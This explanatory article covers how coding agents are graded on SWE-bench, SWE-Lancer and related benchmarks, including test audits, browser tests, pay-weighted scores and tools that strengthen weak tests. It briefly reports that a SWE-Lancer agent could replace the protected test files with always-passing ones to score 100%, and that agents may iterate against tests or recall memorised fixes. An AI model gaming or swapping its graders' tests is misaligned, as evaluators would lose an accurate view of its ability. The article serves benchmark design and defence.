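# Grading code changes in a repository without the tests from the original fix

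## How inherited tests grade a repository change, and where they fail

Coding agents are AI systems that read a software project, edit its files and run commands to finish a programming task. To compare agents, or to decide whether one is good enough to use, people usually run automated tests, which are short programs that call the edited code and check the result. When the task comes from a real project, the tests normally do too. The programmer who originally fixed the problem wrote them to confirm that fix, and people who build benchmarks reuse them to grade other fixes. Because such tests are sometimes missing and sometimes wrong, researchers have also tried other ways of grading, including browser tests, reviews by a project's own maintainers, checklists applied by language models, and votes by users.

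A repository stores a project's code and the history of its changes. An issue is a written report filed there, usually a bug report or a feature request. To resolve an issue, a developer writes a patch, a set of edits usually shown as a list of removed and added lines (a diff), and submits it to the project in a pull request. If the maintainers, who are responsible for the project, approve the patch, they merge it into the code. The merged human solution is the reference patch, or gold patch, and the tests that shipped with it are the inherited tests.

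### From issue to verdict

The best-known benchmark of this kind is *SWE-bench*, for which Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected 93,139 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the 11,407 merged pull requests that resolved an issue and changed test files, then ran each one's tests before and after applying the reference patch. Tests that went from failing to passing, called fail-to-pass tests, check whether a change resolves the issue. Tests that passed both times, called pass-to-pass tests, check whether it breaks the rest of the program. They removed tasks that would not install or run, or that had no fail-to-pass test, which left 2,294. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

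A model gets the issue text and the repository as it stood before the fix. It does not see the tests. Once it has produced a patch, the grading goes like this:

1. Reset the repository to its state before the fix and install the project in an environment that suits that version.
2. Apply the original pull request's changes to the test files.
3. Apply the model's patch. If it does not apply, try to repair its formatting automatically; if that fails too, the score is zero.
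4. Run the test files and record the result of each test.
5. Count the task as resolved only if every fail-to-pass test and every pass-to-pass test passes. A test missing from the results counts as a failure.

A system's resolve rate is the share of tasks on which its patch passes step 5. A patch that fails even one test scores the same as an empty patch.

In the task sphinx-8713, a user of the documentation generator Sphinx reported that one of its extensions formatted the heading "Other Parameters" badly when the setting `napoleon_use_param` was on. The user also pointed to the code that looked responsible. Jimenez and colleagues gave the issue, along with the files that the reference patch edits, to SWE-Llama, a model they had trained for such work. SWE-Llama edited the right function, but its new code behaved as though the setting were always on, whereas the reference patch checks the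 setting first. One of the inherited tests generates documentation with the setting off and compares the output with the correct text. The output didn't match, so the test failed and the task was counted as unresolved.

That verdict was right, since users who had left the setting off would have got faulty documentation. A grader can also make mistakes, either by accepting a wrong or incomplete patch (a false pass) or by rejecting a valid one (a false rejection).

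### Tests written for one fix

Both errors have the same cause. A programmer who writes a test for a pull request already has a solution, and the test only has to show that this solution works. It can therefore rely on a function name the programmer just made up, or skip mistakes the programmer did not make. The benchmark then uses the test as a specification for people who haven't seen that solution, although it wasn't written for that purpose. OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions*, written for the engineers who screened SWE-bench tasks in 2024, state the underlying assumption that the issue text has to be specific enough for the original tests to be fair.

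Inherited tests often depend on details that the issue doesn't mention. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a clear case, pylint-4551. A user of a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs wanted the diagrams to include type hints, the notes in the code that mark an argument as, for instance, a string. The original fix added a helper function named `get_annotation`, and the new test file imports that function by name, though the name doesn't appear in the issue. A patch that draws the diagrams correctly without a function of that name fails with an import error before any test in the file runs.

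Jimenez and colleagues anticipated this problem and tried to exclude tasks whose tests call newly created functions, because nobody can be expected to guess an arbitrary name. They looked for import and attribute errors in the test run before the fix. Pylint-4551 passed both this filter and a later human review. It is in SWE-bench Verified, the 500 tasks that OpenAI kept in 2024 after three experts looked at each of 1,699 candidates.

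The second case, sympy-18199, involves a mathematics library's function for finding roots in modular arithmetic. According to the task description, the function misses the root zero when the number under the root is a multiple of the modulus. The original pull request fixed this and two other reported issues with the function, and the inherited tests cover all three. OpenAI saw models correctly fix the described issue but fail the tests for the other two, which the task description didn't mention.

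*Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that wrongly rejected fixes from nearly every coding system in the study. In django-16667, a task from the web framework Django, a date field crashed when a user entered an enormous year. Thirteen of the fifteen systems made the same natural repair. They added the new error to those the code already caught, so that the field returned the bad date as text, as it did for other malformed input. The reference patch instead returns the string "0-0-0", which the test checks for exactly, although the issue gives no hint of it. None of the fifteen systems resolved the task.

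The same researchers found a false pass in another Django task, django-14122. Django lets a programmer set a default sort order for a kind of record with `Meta.ordering`, or choose the order for a single query with `order_by()`. The reported bug was that the default order leaked into GROUP BY, the part of a database query that determines which rows belong together when the database counts or sums them. A system called Gru removed the code that passes sort fields to GROUP BY. This stopped the leak, but it also kept out fields that a programmer had explicitly requested with `order_by()`, which should be included. The task's only fail-to-pass test uses just a default order, so Gru's patch passed it. The patch also passed the pass-to-pass tests and counted as a success.

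Gerek and colleagues found that regression while trying out a grader that compares patches with a list of requirements. Researchers who wrote additional tests for SWE-bench tasks have also found hundreds of accepted patches that were wrong.

### OpenAI's two audits

Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and another team re-checked every problem they reported. They found material flaws in the tests, the description or both in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. The tests enforced particular implementation details in 35.5% of the tasks, as in pylint-4551, and checked behaviour missing from the description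 in 18.8%, as in sympy-18199. Another 5.1% had assorted problems.

The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI audited. OpenAI picked these tasks because a strong model kept failing them, which made broken tasks more likely to be selected, as Gerek and colleagues also point out. The audit found 82 flawed tasks, about 16% of the benchmark's 500, and did not cover the other 362. The selection also made the audit poorly suited to finding false passes. If a task's tests are weak, o3 will tend to pass them consistently, and the task then never reaches a reviewer.

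Strict tests also favor models that remember the original fix. The tests for the task Django-14725 need a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem statement does not explicitly require. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. The model solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. A model that saw the original fix in training can supply the arbitrary name and pass tests that a better programmer who has not seen the fix would fail.

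OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of longer tasks taken from project histories in a similar way. In July 2026 it audited that benchmark too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automated filter checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts for the 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as possibly broken. Those 286 then went through two reviews. In one, investigator agents repeatedly opened each repository, ran tests and studied the failed attempts, and a researcher made the final judgement. This pipeline marked 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the 731. In the other, five engineers examined each task and formed a view before seeing the pipeline's analysis. They marked 249 as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

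It sorted most of the flaws into four kinds:

- Overly strict tests enforce implementation details that the prompt does not give.
- Underspecified prompts leave out requirements that the hidden tests enforce and that a solver could not reasonably infer.
- Low-coverage tests check too little of the requested feature, so that incomplete patches pass.
- Misleading prompts point towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests. A task from the OpenLibrary project, described in The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, called for one space where the hidden test needed two.

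Low coverage is the problem that lets bad patches pass, while the others mostly cause good patches to fail. The two reviews also differed most on low coverage. The engineers made it the main label for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agent pipeline did so for 4.1%.

The best model had by then passed 80.3% of the public tasks. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, the model must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark, whether through weak tests, a lucky guess or memory. Outsiders can't rescore models on the sound tasks alone, because OpenAI published the findings of its audits but not the labels for individual tasks (Ganhotra, 2026, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*).

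An independent audit of SWE-Bench Pro, from just after OpenAI first recommended the benchmark, found that the most common problem was instead lenient tests, which in many tasks barely checked the behaviour in question. The auditor drew 100 tasks at random and examined them with the help of Claude, Anthropic's model. One task from the forum software NodeBB was to let people register with an invitation token and no email address, but both of its tests supply an email address. The auditor suspects that the benchmark's builders accepted any commit that changed test files, including commits that only adapted old tests to a function's new signature.

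The same audit found a task from the Flipt project that only wrong code can pass. Flipt's developers first implemented the operator "is not one of" so that it did the same as "is one of", and later corrected it. The benchmark uses the tests from before the correction.

One auditor found mostly weak tests, while OpenAI's reviewers found them in fewer than one task in ten. Sampling probably explains part of the difference. The auditor's random sample included tasks that models pass easily, and OpenAI's first filter was less likely to flag those because it worked partly from traces of failed attempts. The standard may also have differed. SWE-Bench Pro adds a list of requirements to its task descriptions, and the auditor found that these lists often go well beyond what the tests check. Counting every unchecked requirement against the tests would make many of them look lenient. One person working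 with a model is weaker evidence than five engineers per task, but the auditor's sample is fairer, and it suggests that OpenAI's figures for low coverage are too low.

### Where inherited tests are no help

Better tests would fix some of these problems, but many changes have no tests to inherit. Jimenez and colleagues started with 93,139 pull requests from popular projects, which they chose partly for their good test coverage, and only about one in forty became a usable task. A company that wants to try an agent on its own code cannot know beforehand whether a given past change came with tests, or whether those tests cover the change.

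Running the tests also requires an environment with the right language version, the right dependencies and a working build. Gerek and colleagues note that the cost of building and maintaining one is hard to predict and recurs for every repository. Jimenez and colleagues set up their environments by hand, one for each release version of each project.

Inherited tests can also be unreliable when a task has many valid solutions. A seven-line bug fix leaves little room for variety, though django-16667 shows that two reasonable programmers can still write different fixes. A new feature leaves open its function names, its file layout and often its whole architecture, so tests written for one solution may reject other valid ones. Comparing a patch with the reference patch line by line doesn't solve this, because it penalises every valid solution that looks different.

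Finally, maintainers may reject a patch that works. Jimenez and colleagues warned in 2023 that passing tests was not enough to show that models' code was reliable, because it was often less comprehensive, efficient or readable than code written by people. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) that maintainers would reject many patches that pass the SWE-bench tests.

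## SWE-Lancer: browser tests written by engineers and scores weighted by pay

When a change has no usable tests, engineers can write new ones. OpenAI took this approach for SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork, released in February 2025. Professional software engineers wrote tests that operate the finished application in a web browser, as a customer would. Each job also has a price, the amount a freelancer received for it, so OpenAI could report a model's results in dollars as well as in tasks solved. Prices ranged from $50 for a bug fix to $32,000 for a new feature (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI SWE-Lancer Research*).

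OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* separates coding tasks, in which the model has to change the program, from manager tasks, in which it reads several proposals for solving an issue and picks one.

### A coding task from start to payout

The UK AI Security Institute publishes a version of SWE-Lancer that outsiders can run, as part of a collection named Inspect Evals. All of its tasks come from Expensify, an application for expense reports whose code is public. The system card and the documentation for Inspect Evals' *SWE-Lancer* together show how a coding task runs:

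1. The agent receives the issue text, which gives the steps that reproduce the problem and the behaviour the client wants, along with the Expensify code from before the fix. It works in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and software, and can run shell commands and Python there. OpenAI does not give it the tests.
2. The agent edits the code until it considers the job done.
3. The grader rebuilds the application from the edited code and starts its server.
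4. A script written with Playwright, a library for controlling browsers, opens the application, clicks and types its way through the task, and checks what appears on the page.
5. If the tests pass, the agent "earns" the full price of the job. If they fail, it earns nothing.

*GUI-GENESIS* (2026), a project that generates practice applications for AI agents, includes a short script of this kind. The script opens the application in a window the size of a phone screen and waits up to five seconds for a field with the identifier `city-search-input`. Then it types a city name and presses Enter. If any step causes an error, the test stops and fails.

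Each test suite went through three independent reviews before OpenAI used it, more checking than most inherited tests get, but some faults remained. Inspect Evals lists 198 coding tasks and 265 manager tasks but excludes three of the coding tasks because of problems with them, so a full run has 460 tasks.

Agents can also try the application before they submit their work. The Inspect Evals version gives them a "user tool" that recompiles the code, starts the server and runs Playwright tests, which takes three to four minutes per run. The scorer follows the same steps and differs only in how it handles output and logs. That difference matters because an agent that sees how the application behaves can check its work as a freelancer would, but one that sees each test pass or fail could keep changing the code until they all passed.

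Trying the application in a browser seems to help agents fix bugs. In *SWEeper-Bench*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) had agents find and fix bugs in web applications. When they removed the instruction to test in the browser for two models, both almost stopped opening it, although it was still installed. GLM 5.3's pass rate fell from 43.5% to 31.5%, and GPT-5.6 Luna's from 42.0% to 39.5%. The benefit is probably smaller in SWE-Lancer, where the issue text already describes the bug.

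In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found a serious flaw in the original setup. The test files were in an archive the agent could reach, and although a password protected their contents, the agent could replace them without it. It could therefore swap in tests that always pass and score 100% without solving any task. This flaw is unrelated to the quality of the tests, and a benchmark can fix it by adding them only after the agent has finished.

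### Scores in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's first results, as Inspect Evals gives them, had GPT-4o solving 8.0% of the coding tasks. The best of the first three models was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for which Crouse reports 26.2%. The scores OpenAI has published since then for its own models are much higher:

| Model | Coding tasks solved | Manager tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0% | 37.0% |
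| GPT-4.5 | 20% | 44% |
| Deep research | about 46% | about 51% |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.6% | not reported |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 76.0% | not reported |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 81.4% | not reported |

The last three rows come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex*, published on February 5, 2026. Its 81.4% seems to be the latest SWE-Lancer score. The coding table in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4*, the next release, does not include the benchmark.

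These figures don't all describe the same set of tasks. Inspect Evals notes that the number of tasks has changed since the first release, and OpenAI gives no task count beside its 2026 scores. But a change of tasks couldn't plausibly explain the rise from 8% to 81%. The 5.4-point gap between the two Codex models is less certain to reflect a real difference, because with about 200 tasks each score has a standard error of nearly three points.

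If GPT-5.3-Codex passes 81.4% of the tasks, at most 18.6% of them can have tests that no valid patch would pass. High scores on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro were weaker evidence that valid patches can pass, because those tests give a model more names to recall from the original fix than browser tests do. The 81.4% score puts no upper limit on how many of the passes are false.

### Manager tasks

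Grading a manager task requires no tests. The model reads the proposals that freelancers wrote for an issue, each with a diagnosis and a planned solution, and gets credit if it picks the same one as the original manager. This takes almost no work to grade, but it treats one person's decision as the only right answer.

In *SWE-Manager*, Tan, Deng and colleagues (2026) used SWE-Lancer's data collection method to gather 2,852 public issues, each with a bounty and at least two complete proposals. They read 339 of the discussions closely and found that most choices between proposals rested on sound engineering reasons. The main reason was risk and safety in 42.8% of cases, usually a preference for a small change that would be easy to verify. In 29.2% it was the depth of the fix, for example whether it removed the cause of the bug or only the symptom, and in 16.2% it was ease of maintenance.

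But in all 339 cases the maintainers compared proposals under the circumstances of that issue, so a losing proposal may still have been workable. Speed of delivery decided 14 cases, and fit with the product decided 26. A model working from the issue and a snapshot of the code can easily miss such considerations, and it gets no credit for choosing the second-best of two good plans. In 80.5% of cases, discussion among maintainers and freelancers shaped the final direction, so the project often built something slightly different from the proposal recorded as correct.

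Low scores on manager tasks are hard to interpret without a guessing baseline, and Zhu and colleagues point out that OpenAI did not report how trivial agents perform on the benchmark. The issues Tan and colleagues collected have 2.63 proposals on average, so a random pick would be right at least 38% of the time. If SWE-Lancer's tasks offer about as many, GPT-4o's score of 37.0% is no better than guessing. They may offer more, which would make the same score more impressive.

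Tan and colleagues also tested whether agreeing with the original manager leads to better code. They trained a small model, SWE-Manager-8B, on maintainers' past choices, and it picked the original proposal in 53.21% of SWE-Lancer's manager tasks, against 44.15% for GPT-5. They then used each model as the manager in a coding workflow, where some agents write proposals, the manager selects and refines one, and another agent implements it. The workflow solved 55.6% of the coding tasks with either manager, 7.1 points more than a coding agent working without a proposal. Planning first therefore seems to have helped, but SWE-Manager-8B's nine-point lead in agreement with the original managers did not lead to more working patches. The proposals in this experiment came from AI agents and may have differed less than freelancers' proposals do, which would make the choice between them matter less.

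### What a browser test catches and misses

A browser test can spot failures that no single part of the code reveals. In one bug used by Yao and colleagues, from the project management tool Focalboard, a board shared with a colleague never appeared in the colleague's sidebar. The owner saw nothing wrong, and the colleague could open the board through a direct link. A tester needs nine steps and two accounts to see the fault. The project's existing unit tests, which check small pieces of code in isolation, were misleading because they required the sidebar to stay as it was. Claude Opus 5 reached the empty sidebar, consulted those tests and concluded that the behaviour was intended.

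Browser tests also let programmers organise the code as they like. The inherited tests in the pylint task import a helper function by name, but a test that checked only the finished diagram would not depend on that name.

That freedom doesn't extend to the page itself, because a script has to find the button before it can click it. It usually does so with a selector, a short expression that picks out an element by its identifier, visible text or position on the page. A patch that fixes the bug but renames the button can therefore fail. The problem is worse for new features, because the agent has to create the button. Unless the issue specifies the label, the test again depends on a name that nobody could be expected to guess.

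Selectors also break when a website's owner redesigns it. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to live websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome section of OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, and lowered one agent's score in that section by 28 percentage points. SWE-Lancer avoids this problem by using fixed copies of Expensify, so only the agent's own edits can change the interface.

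Tests can also reject a correct patch because a page loads too slowly. According to Zhu and colleagues, SWE-Lancer's tests contain hard-coded timeouts, so the same patch could pass on a fast machine and fail on a slow or busy one. If a correct patch times out once in fifty runs on every task, a perfect agent scores 98% on average. Rerunning failed tests helps, as does testing the reference patch on the same machine, since a timeout there suggests a problem with the setup.

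False passes mostly come from paths the script does not take. A test of the Focalboard fix might share one board with one colleague but never try removing that colleague or sharing with a whole team. Zhu and colleagues recommend that browser tests cover every branch of a user's workflow. They mark SWE-Lancer down for having no objective measure of its tests' quality, such as code coverage, which is the share of the program that runs during the tests. *WebCraftBench* (2026), which evaluates newly generated web applications, instead explores the application and uses coverage to decide where to look next. This reaches places a fixed script would skip, but someone still has to decide whether the behavior it finds there is correct.

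Browser tests miss much of what matters about a patch because it never appears on the web page. They don't detect duplicated code, and they detect a security hole only if someone wrote a step that tries to exploit it.

### Scripts or agents at the browser

Several newer benchmarks use a browser to grade code, though mostly for applications that a model has written from scratch. The simplest compare how the page looks. *Beyond NL2Code* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that this pushes research towards programs that merely look correct. Among benchmarks that interact with the page, *Cookie-Bench* (2026) distinguishes fixed from improvised interaction. Web-Bench and FrontendBench, like SWE-Lancer, run scripts that people prepared in advance. In WebCompass, an AI agent works through a checklist and devises its own tests, and *WebUIProof* (2026) also uses a browser agent for testing. The grading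 agent of sudo L7 may also open a browser as one of several sources of evidence.

A middle option is for people to write the steps and an agent to carry them out. *Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach because it grades whole applications, whose layout can't be known in advance. The benchmark has 100 specifications and 964 workflows, such as creating an account, writing a post and signing out. An agent performs each workflow in the browser and marks every step as passed or failed. The workflow passes if at least 90% of its steps succeed. This threshold allows for minor failures, but an average workflow has only ten or eleven steps, so it can pass with one failed step even if that step was the main thing being tested.

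The larger worry is whether the agent's marks are right. Tran and colleagues had people carry out the same steps by hand on 18 applications. The human testers agreed with each other on 88.6% to 93.6% of steps. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 controlling the browser, the agent agreed with them on 86.4%, which is close to human consistency. With GPT-5.2, it agreed on 36.1%. Random guessing would agree half the time, so GPT-5.2 must have been making a systematic mistake. GPT-5.2 was also far cheaper, at $0.093 per workflow against $1.48 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which agreed with people about as often as Sonnet 4.5. At the higher price, grading one system on the 473 test workflows costs about $700.

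*Are Autonomous Web Agents Good Testers?* (2025) compared two older testing agents built on GPT-4o, and both tended to report failures in software that worked. A grader that made the same error would reject valid patches, much as tests with brittle selectors do.

SWEeper-Bench is the most similar to SWE-Lancer among these benchmarks, because its agents repair existing programs. It has 200 tasks from 200 open-source web applications. Yao and colleagues wrote two tests for each task as plain instructions with criteria for passing and failing. The target test reproduces the bug, and the preservation test checks that nearby features still work. To run the tests, an agent follows the instructions in the browser without seeing the source code.

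They checked this grader by running it three times on every buggy version and every reference fix, without information about where either came from. The target test passed on 0.2% of the buggy versions and 99.8% of the fixed ones, at a cost of $0.16 per task. The grader was very reliable on these versions, but they are the easiest cases because the buggy version leaves the bug fully in place and the reference fix removes it exactly as the project did. A partial fix, or a good one with an unfamiliar layout, is harder to judge.

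When Yao and colleagues gave five agents a full description of the bug, each agent passed at least 96.0% of the tasks. This is indirect evidence that the grader does not often reject valid but unfamiliar repairs, because frequent rejections would have lowered the scores. Whether it passes partial fixes is still an open question, and an easy way to check would be to add control patches with deliberate gaps.

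Scripts still have the advantage for a known application with stable labels, because they do the same thing on every run and take almost no compute to repeat. Agents make more sense when the programmer chooses the layout. An agent's verdicts depend on its model, so anyone comparing two scores needs to know that the same model graded both.

### How a pay-weighted score works

Ordinary accuracy counts every task equally. A pay-weighted score counts each task by its price. If task *i* has price *wᵢ*, and *xᵢ* is 1 when the agent solves it and 0 when it doesn't, then

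money earned = Σ *wᵢxᵢ*

share of the money = Σ *wᵢxᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*

Inspect Evals reports accuracy together with the total earned.

Weighting makes a score noisier, because a few expensive tasks can decide it. To see by how much, suppose that an agent solves each task independently with the same probability *p*. Its accuracy on *n* tasks then has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. Its share of the money has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*) × Σ*w*² / (Σ*w*)². The two expressions match if we replace *n* with

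effective number of tasks = (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*²

When all prices are equal, this is just the number of tasks. The more unequal they are, the smaller it gets.

In a hypothetical benchmark with 99 tasks at $500 and one at $32,000, the prices add up to $81,500 and their squares to 1,048,750,000. Dividing 81,500² by the sum of the squares gives 6.3, so the 100 tasks estimate an agent's share of the money about as precisely as six equally priced tasks would. An agent that solves everything except the expensive task has an accuracy of 99% but earns 61% of the money. For an agent with a 50% chance of solving each task, the standard error is 5 percentage points for accuracy and 20 for the share of the money.

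SWE-Lancer's prices are less lopsided than that, but the effect still appears in published results. OpenAI reports that GPT-4.5 solved 44% of the manager tasks and earned $144,500, while Tan and colleagues report that GPT-5 solved the same share and earned $99,875. Tan and colleagues' percentages imply that the manager tasks were worth about $264,500 in total, so two models with equal accuracy earned 55% and 38% of the money.

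Some of that difference may be real, since the models may be better at different kinds of issue and the two teams ran them separately. Chance could also account for it. Under the same assumptions as before, the typical gap between an agent's accuracy and its share of the money is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*) × (1/effective number − 1/*n*). With 265 tasks and an effective number of 30, the gap would be about 8.5 points. GPT-4.5's share was nearly 11 points above its accuracy and GPT-5's was 6 below, so an effective number in the dozens would fit, though this is a rough estimate from two results. The data include a price for every task, so anyone who reports earnings can calculate the actual effective number.

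Even the effective number is too high for a benchmark like this, because the formula assumes that results on different tasks are independent, and all of these tasks come from a single application. An agent that misunderstands how Expensify stores its data may fail a whole group of them. Zhu and colleagues criticise SWE-Lancer for reporting no measure of statistical significance, which matters more for the dollar score than for accuracy.

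### What the price of a job measures

The argument for weighting scores by pay is that clients paid these amounts for the work. A $32,000 feature presumably mattered more to the client than a $50 bug fix, and most people would expect it to be harder, but both count equally toward accuracy.

These results give little reason to use a task's price as a measure of its difficulty, though with so few effective tasks they can't rule out a link. If higher-priced tasks were harder, models would tend to earn a smaller share of the money than the share of tasks they solve, and this happens only some of the time. On coding tasks, GPT-4.5 solved 20% and earned 18% of the money ($41,625 of about $236,300, which is the full $500,800 minus the manager tasks). On manager tasks, GPT-5's share of the money was also lower than its accuracy, but GPT-4.5's was considerably higher, and SWE-Manager-8B solved 53%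 and earned 58%. A price also depends on how urgent the job was and who was available to do it. The share of models that solve a task is a more direct measure of its difficulty for models.

Price is a better guide to economic value, at least for coding tasks, though even there the fee covered more than a patch. In the issues that Tan and colleagues collected, the people who received the bounties first wrote a proposal, and most of the discussions went on to refine the plan. A model in SWE-Lancer starts from a cleaned-up description and stops once the tests pass. SWE-Lancer also doesn't penalize a bad patch, whereas a client would have to find the fault and pay someone to fix it.

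In manager tasks, the model is credited with an issue's full price for choosing the right proposal, although a freelancer earned that price for completing the work. GPT-4.5's $144,500 is the total value of the projects for which it chose the same proposal as was originally chosen. Nobody paid that amount for choosing proposals. A single earnings total therefore mixes pay for coding with the value of projects the model only chose proposals for.

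Other benchmarks attach money to their tasks in ways that avoid some of these problems. MLE-bench consists of 75 machine-learning competitions with $1.9 million in prizes, but OpenAI scores models by the share of competitions in which they win at least a bronze medal. The prizes indicate the scale of the work and don't affect the ranking.

In MakeMePay, a simulated con game that OpenAI uses to test manipulation, money is the outcome being measured. One model tries to persuade another to hand over some of its $100, in 1,000 separate conversations. GPT-4.5 obtained a payment most often, in 57% of conversations, but OpenAI's deep research model obtained the largest share of the money, 21%, because GPT-4.5 tended to ask for only two or three dollars. Counting payments and counting dollars put different models first, as can happen in SWE-Lancer, but here the difference comes from the models' behavior.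 Because every conversation has the same $100 at stake, no single conversation can have a large effect on the result.

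## UTBoost, SWE-ABS and SWE-Bench Pro: strengthening mined tasks

Writing new browser tests for every job, as OpenAI did for SWE-Lancer, takes a lot of engineers' time. Repairing tasks that researchers have already mined from project histories takes less. Researchers can add tests where the existing ones are too weak. If the tests are too strict, researchers can loosen them or add the missing details to the task description. UTBoost and SWE-ABS mainly add tests to SWE-bench, while SWE-Bench Pro mainly adds details to its task descriptions.

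### UTBoost

Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, had a language model write extra tests for SWE-bench tasks. They reasoned that if two patches both resolve an issue, they should get the same results on any test of that issue. An agent's patch that fails a test the reference patch passes is therefore suspicious. The procedure has six steps:

1. Collect the agents' patches that pass the inherited tests.
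2. Show GPT-4o the issue, the inherited tests and a tree of the project's files, and ask which three files are the likeliest places for new tests. Then narrow the search to particular functions and lines.
3. Have the model write tests for those places, along with any imports they need. Sample 61 answers per task, nearly all at high randomness settings, so that the tests vary.
4. Run the new tests on the reference patch and on each agent's patch.
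5. Where the results differ, have two people read the tests and the patches and agree on whether the inherited tests missed a real fault.
6. If they did, add the new tests to the task.

In seaborn-3010, for example, a plotting library's curve-fitting function had to handle missing data. The inherited test has missing values in both x and y. A patch from an IBM agent dropped the missing values from each column separately and raised an error if the columns then differed in length. It passed the inherited test but failed a new one with a missing value only in x.

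Step 5 includes human review because a disagreement may mean that the agent's patch is faulty or that the new test checks something the issue doesn't specify.

Yu and colleagues found 36 tasks with insufficient tests, 23 of them in SWE-bench Lite (a 300-task subset) and 26 in SWE-bench Verified, with some in both. On those tasks, the new tests rejected 170 of the 599 patches that had passed before in Lite (28.4%) and 92 of 584 in Verified (15.7%). These percentages cover only the tasks UTBoost had identified as poorly tested, so the share across the whole benchmark is much lower. The score of the leading agent on Verified, from Amazon, dropped from 55.0% to 53.6%.

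Part of that drop came from a separate fix to SWE-bench's parser, which reads test results from a text log and made mistakes when a result ran over two lines. In django-13710, the parser recorded the comment "Regression for #9362" as the name of a test. The corrected parser changed the recorded tests in more than half of the tasks and exposed 64 wrong patches in Lite and 79 in Verified.

Generating the tests cost $1.60 per task. But UTBoost can find a gap in a task's tests only after an agent's incorrect patch has passed them, so it can't be used on tasks that no agent has passed.

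### When a passing patch behaves differently

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examines the 877 passing patches that three systems produced for SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so it can miss a patch that breaks another part of the program. When Wang and colleagues ran all the developers' tests except those for coding style, 7.8% of the passing patches failed a test that the reference patch passed. This lowered the three systems' resolve rates by 4.5 percentage points on average.

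They then looked for differences that no existing test reveals. Their tool, PatchDiff, picks functions that existing tests call directly and that lead to the changed code. It gives GPT-4o mini both patches and asks for a test that passes with one and fails with the other. To exclude unstable tests, they ran each one 20 times per patch and kept it only if it passed every time with one patch and failed at least once with the other. They found such a test for 29.6% of the passing patches.

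A difference in behaviour isn't always an error, so they inspected 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51. One of the undecided patches fixed a crash when a program saved a matplotlib figure to a file. With this patch, the reloaded figure no longer had its canvas (the object it is drawn on), while with the reference patch the canvas stayed available. The issue didn't specify which behaviour its author wanted.

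Wang and colleagues extrapolated that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong, which inflated resolve rates by a little over 6 points. If the undecided patches were all wrong too, the same calculation would give about 31%. Any such estimate therefore depends heavily on how researchers treat behaviour that the issue doesn't specify.

### SWE-ABS: from untested code to plausible wrong patches

UTBoost's lead author later worked on *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which looks directly for gaps in a task's tests and strengthens the tests in two stages.

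The first stage adds tests for code that the existing tests never run. GPT-5 writes an initial set of tests from the issue, the reference patch and the inherited tests, then revises any that seem tied to the reference patch. Program slicing then picks out the lines connected to the change, which are those that set values the changed code uses and those that use values it sets. The slice stays within the same function or class because tracing connections through a whole project would take too long. The model then writes tests for any lines in the slice that no test has run yet.

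Even if a test runs a faulty line, it may not check the result. In the second stage, the model therefore writes up to two plausible but wrong patches per task. These patches must pass the inherited tests. Three model judges vote on whether each patch is relevant to the issue and whether it behaves differently from the reference patch. If a wrong patch also passes the tests from the first stage, the model writes another test that the reference patch passes and the wrong patch fails.

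The data format in the task astropy-14365 marks a missing value with the word NO, in any mix of upper and lower case. The model's patch accepted only "NO" and "no". The inherited tests use only those two spellings, so the patch passed, although it would fail on a file containing "No".

Yu and colleagues ran the strengthened tests on 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 systems on SWE-bench Verified. The tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.8%), including at least one for 251 of the 500 tasks. The best system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth. The whole process cost $2.50 per task.

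Slicing contributed little to the gain. The initial tests alone rejected patches in 190 tasks, the tests written after slicing raised that to 198, and the second stage raised it to 251. Most of the gain came from asking a stronger model for more tests and from the deliberately wrong patches.

### A worked example: django-11276

In *Probe to Generate*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) also use wrong patches to find gaps, with a tool called PROBE. One example involves two connected functions in Django. The function `escape()` replaces characters that have a special meaning on web pages with codes, so that a browser displays them as ordinary text. The issue called for changing the format of those codes. But `urlize()`, which turns web addresses into links, takes escaped text and has to convert the codes back to characters first.

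The reference patch updates both functions. The agent Trae updated only `escape()`, so `urlize()` still looked for the old codes. Its patch passed because the inherited test checks only what `escape()` returns.

PROBE exposes this gap without using Trae's patch:

1. Change the reference patch slightly, here in the part that updates `urlize()`.
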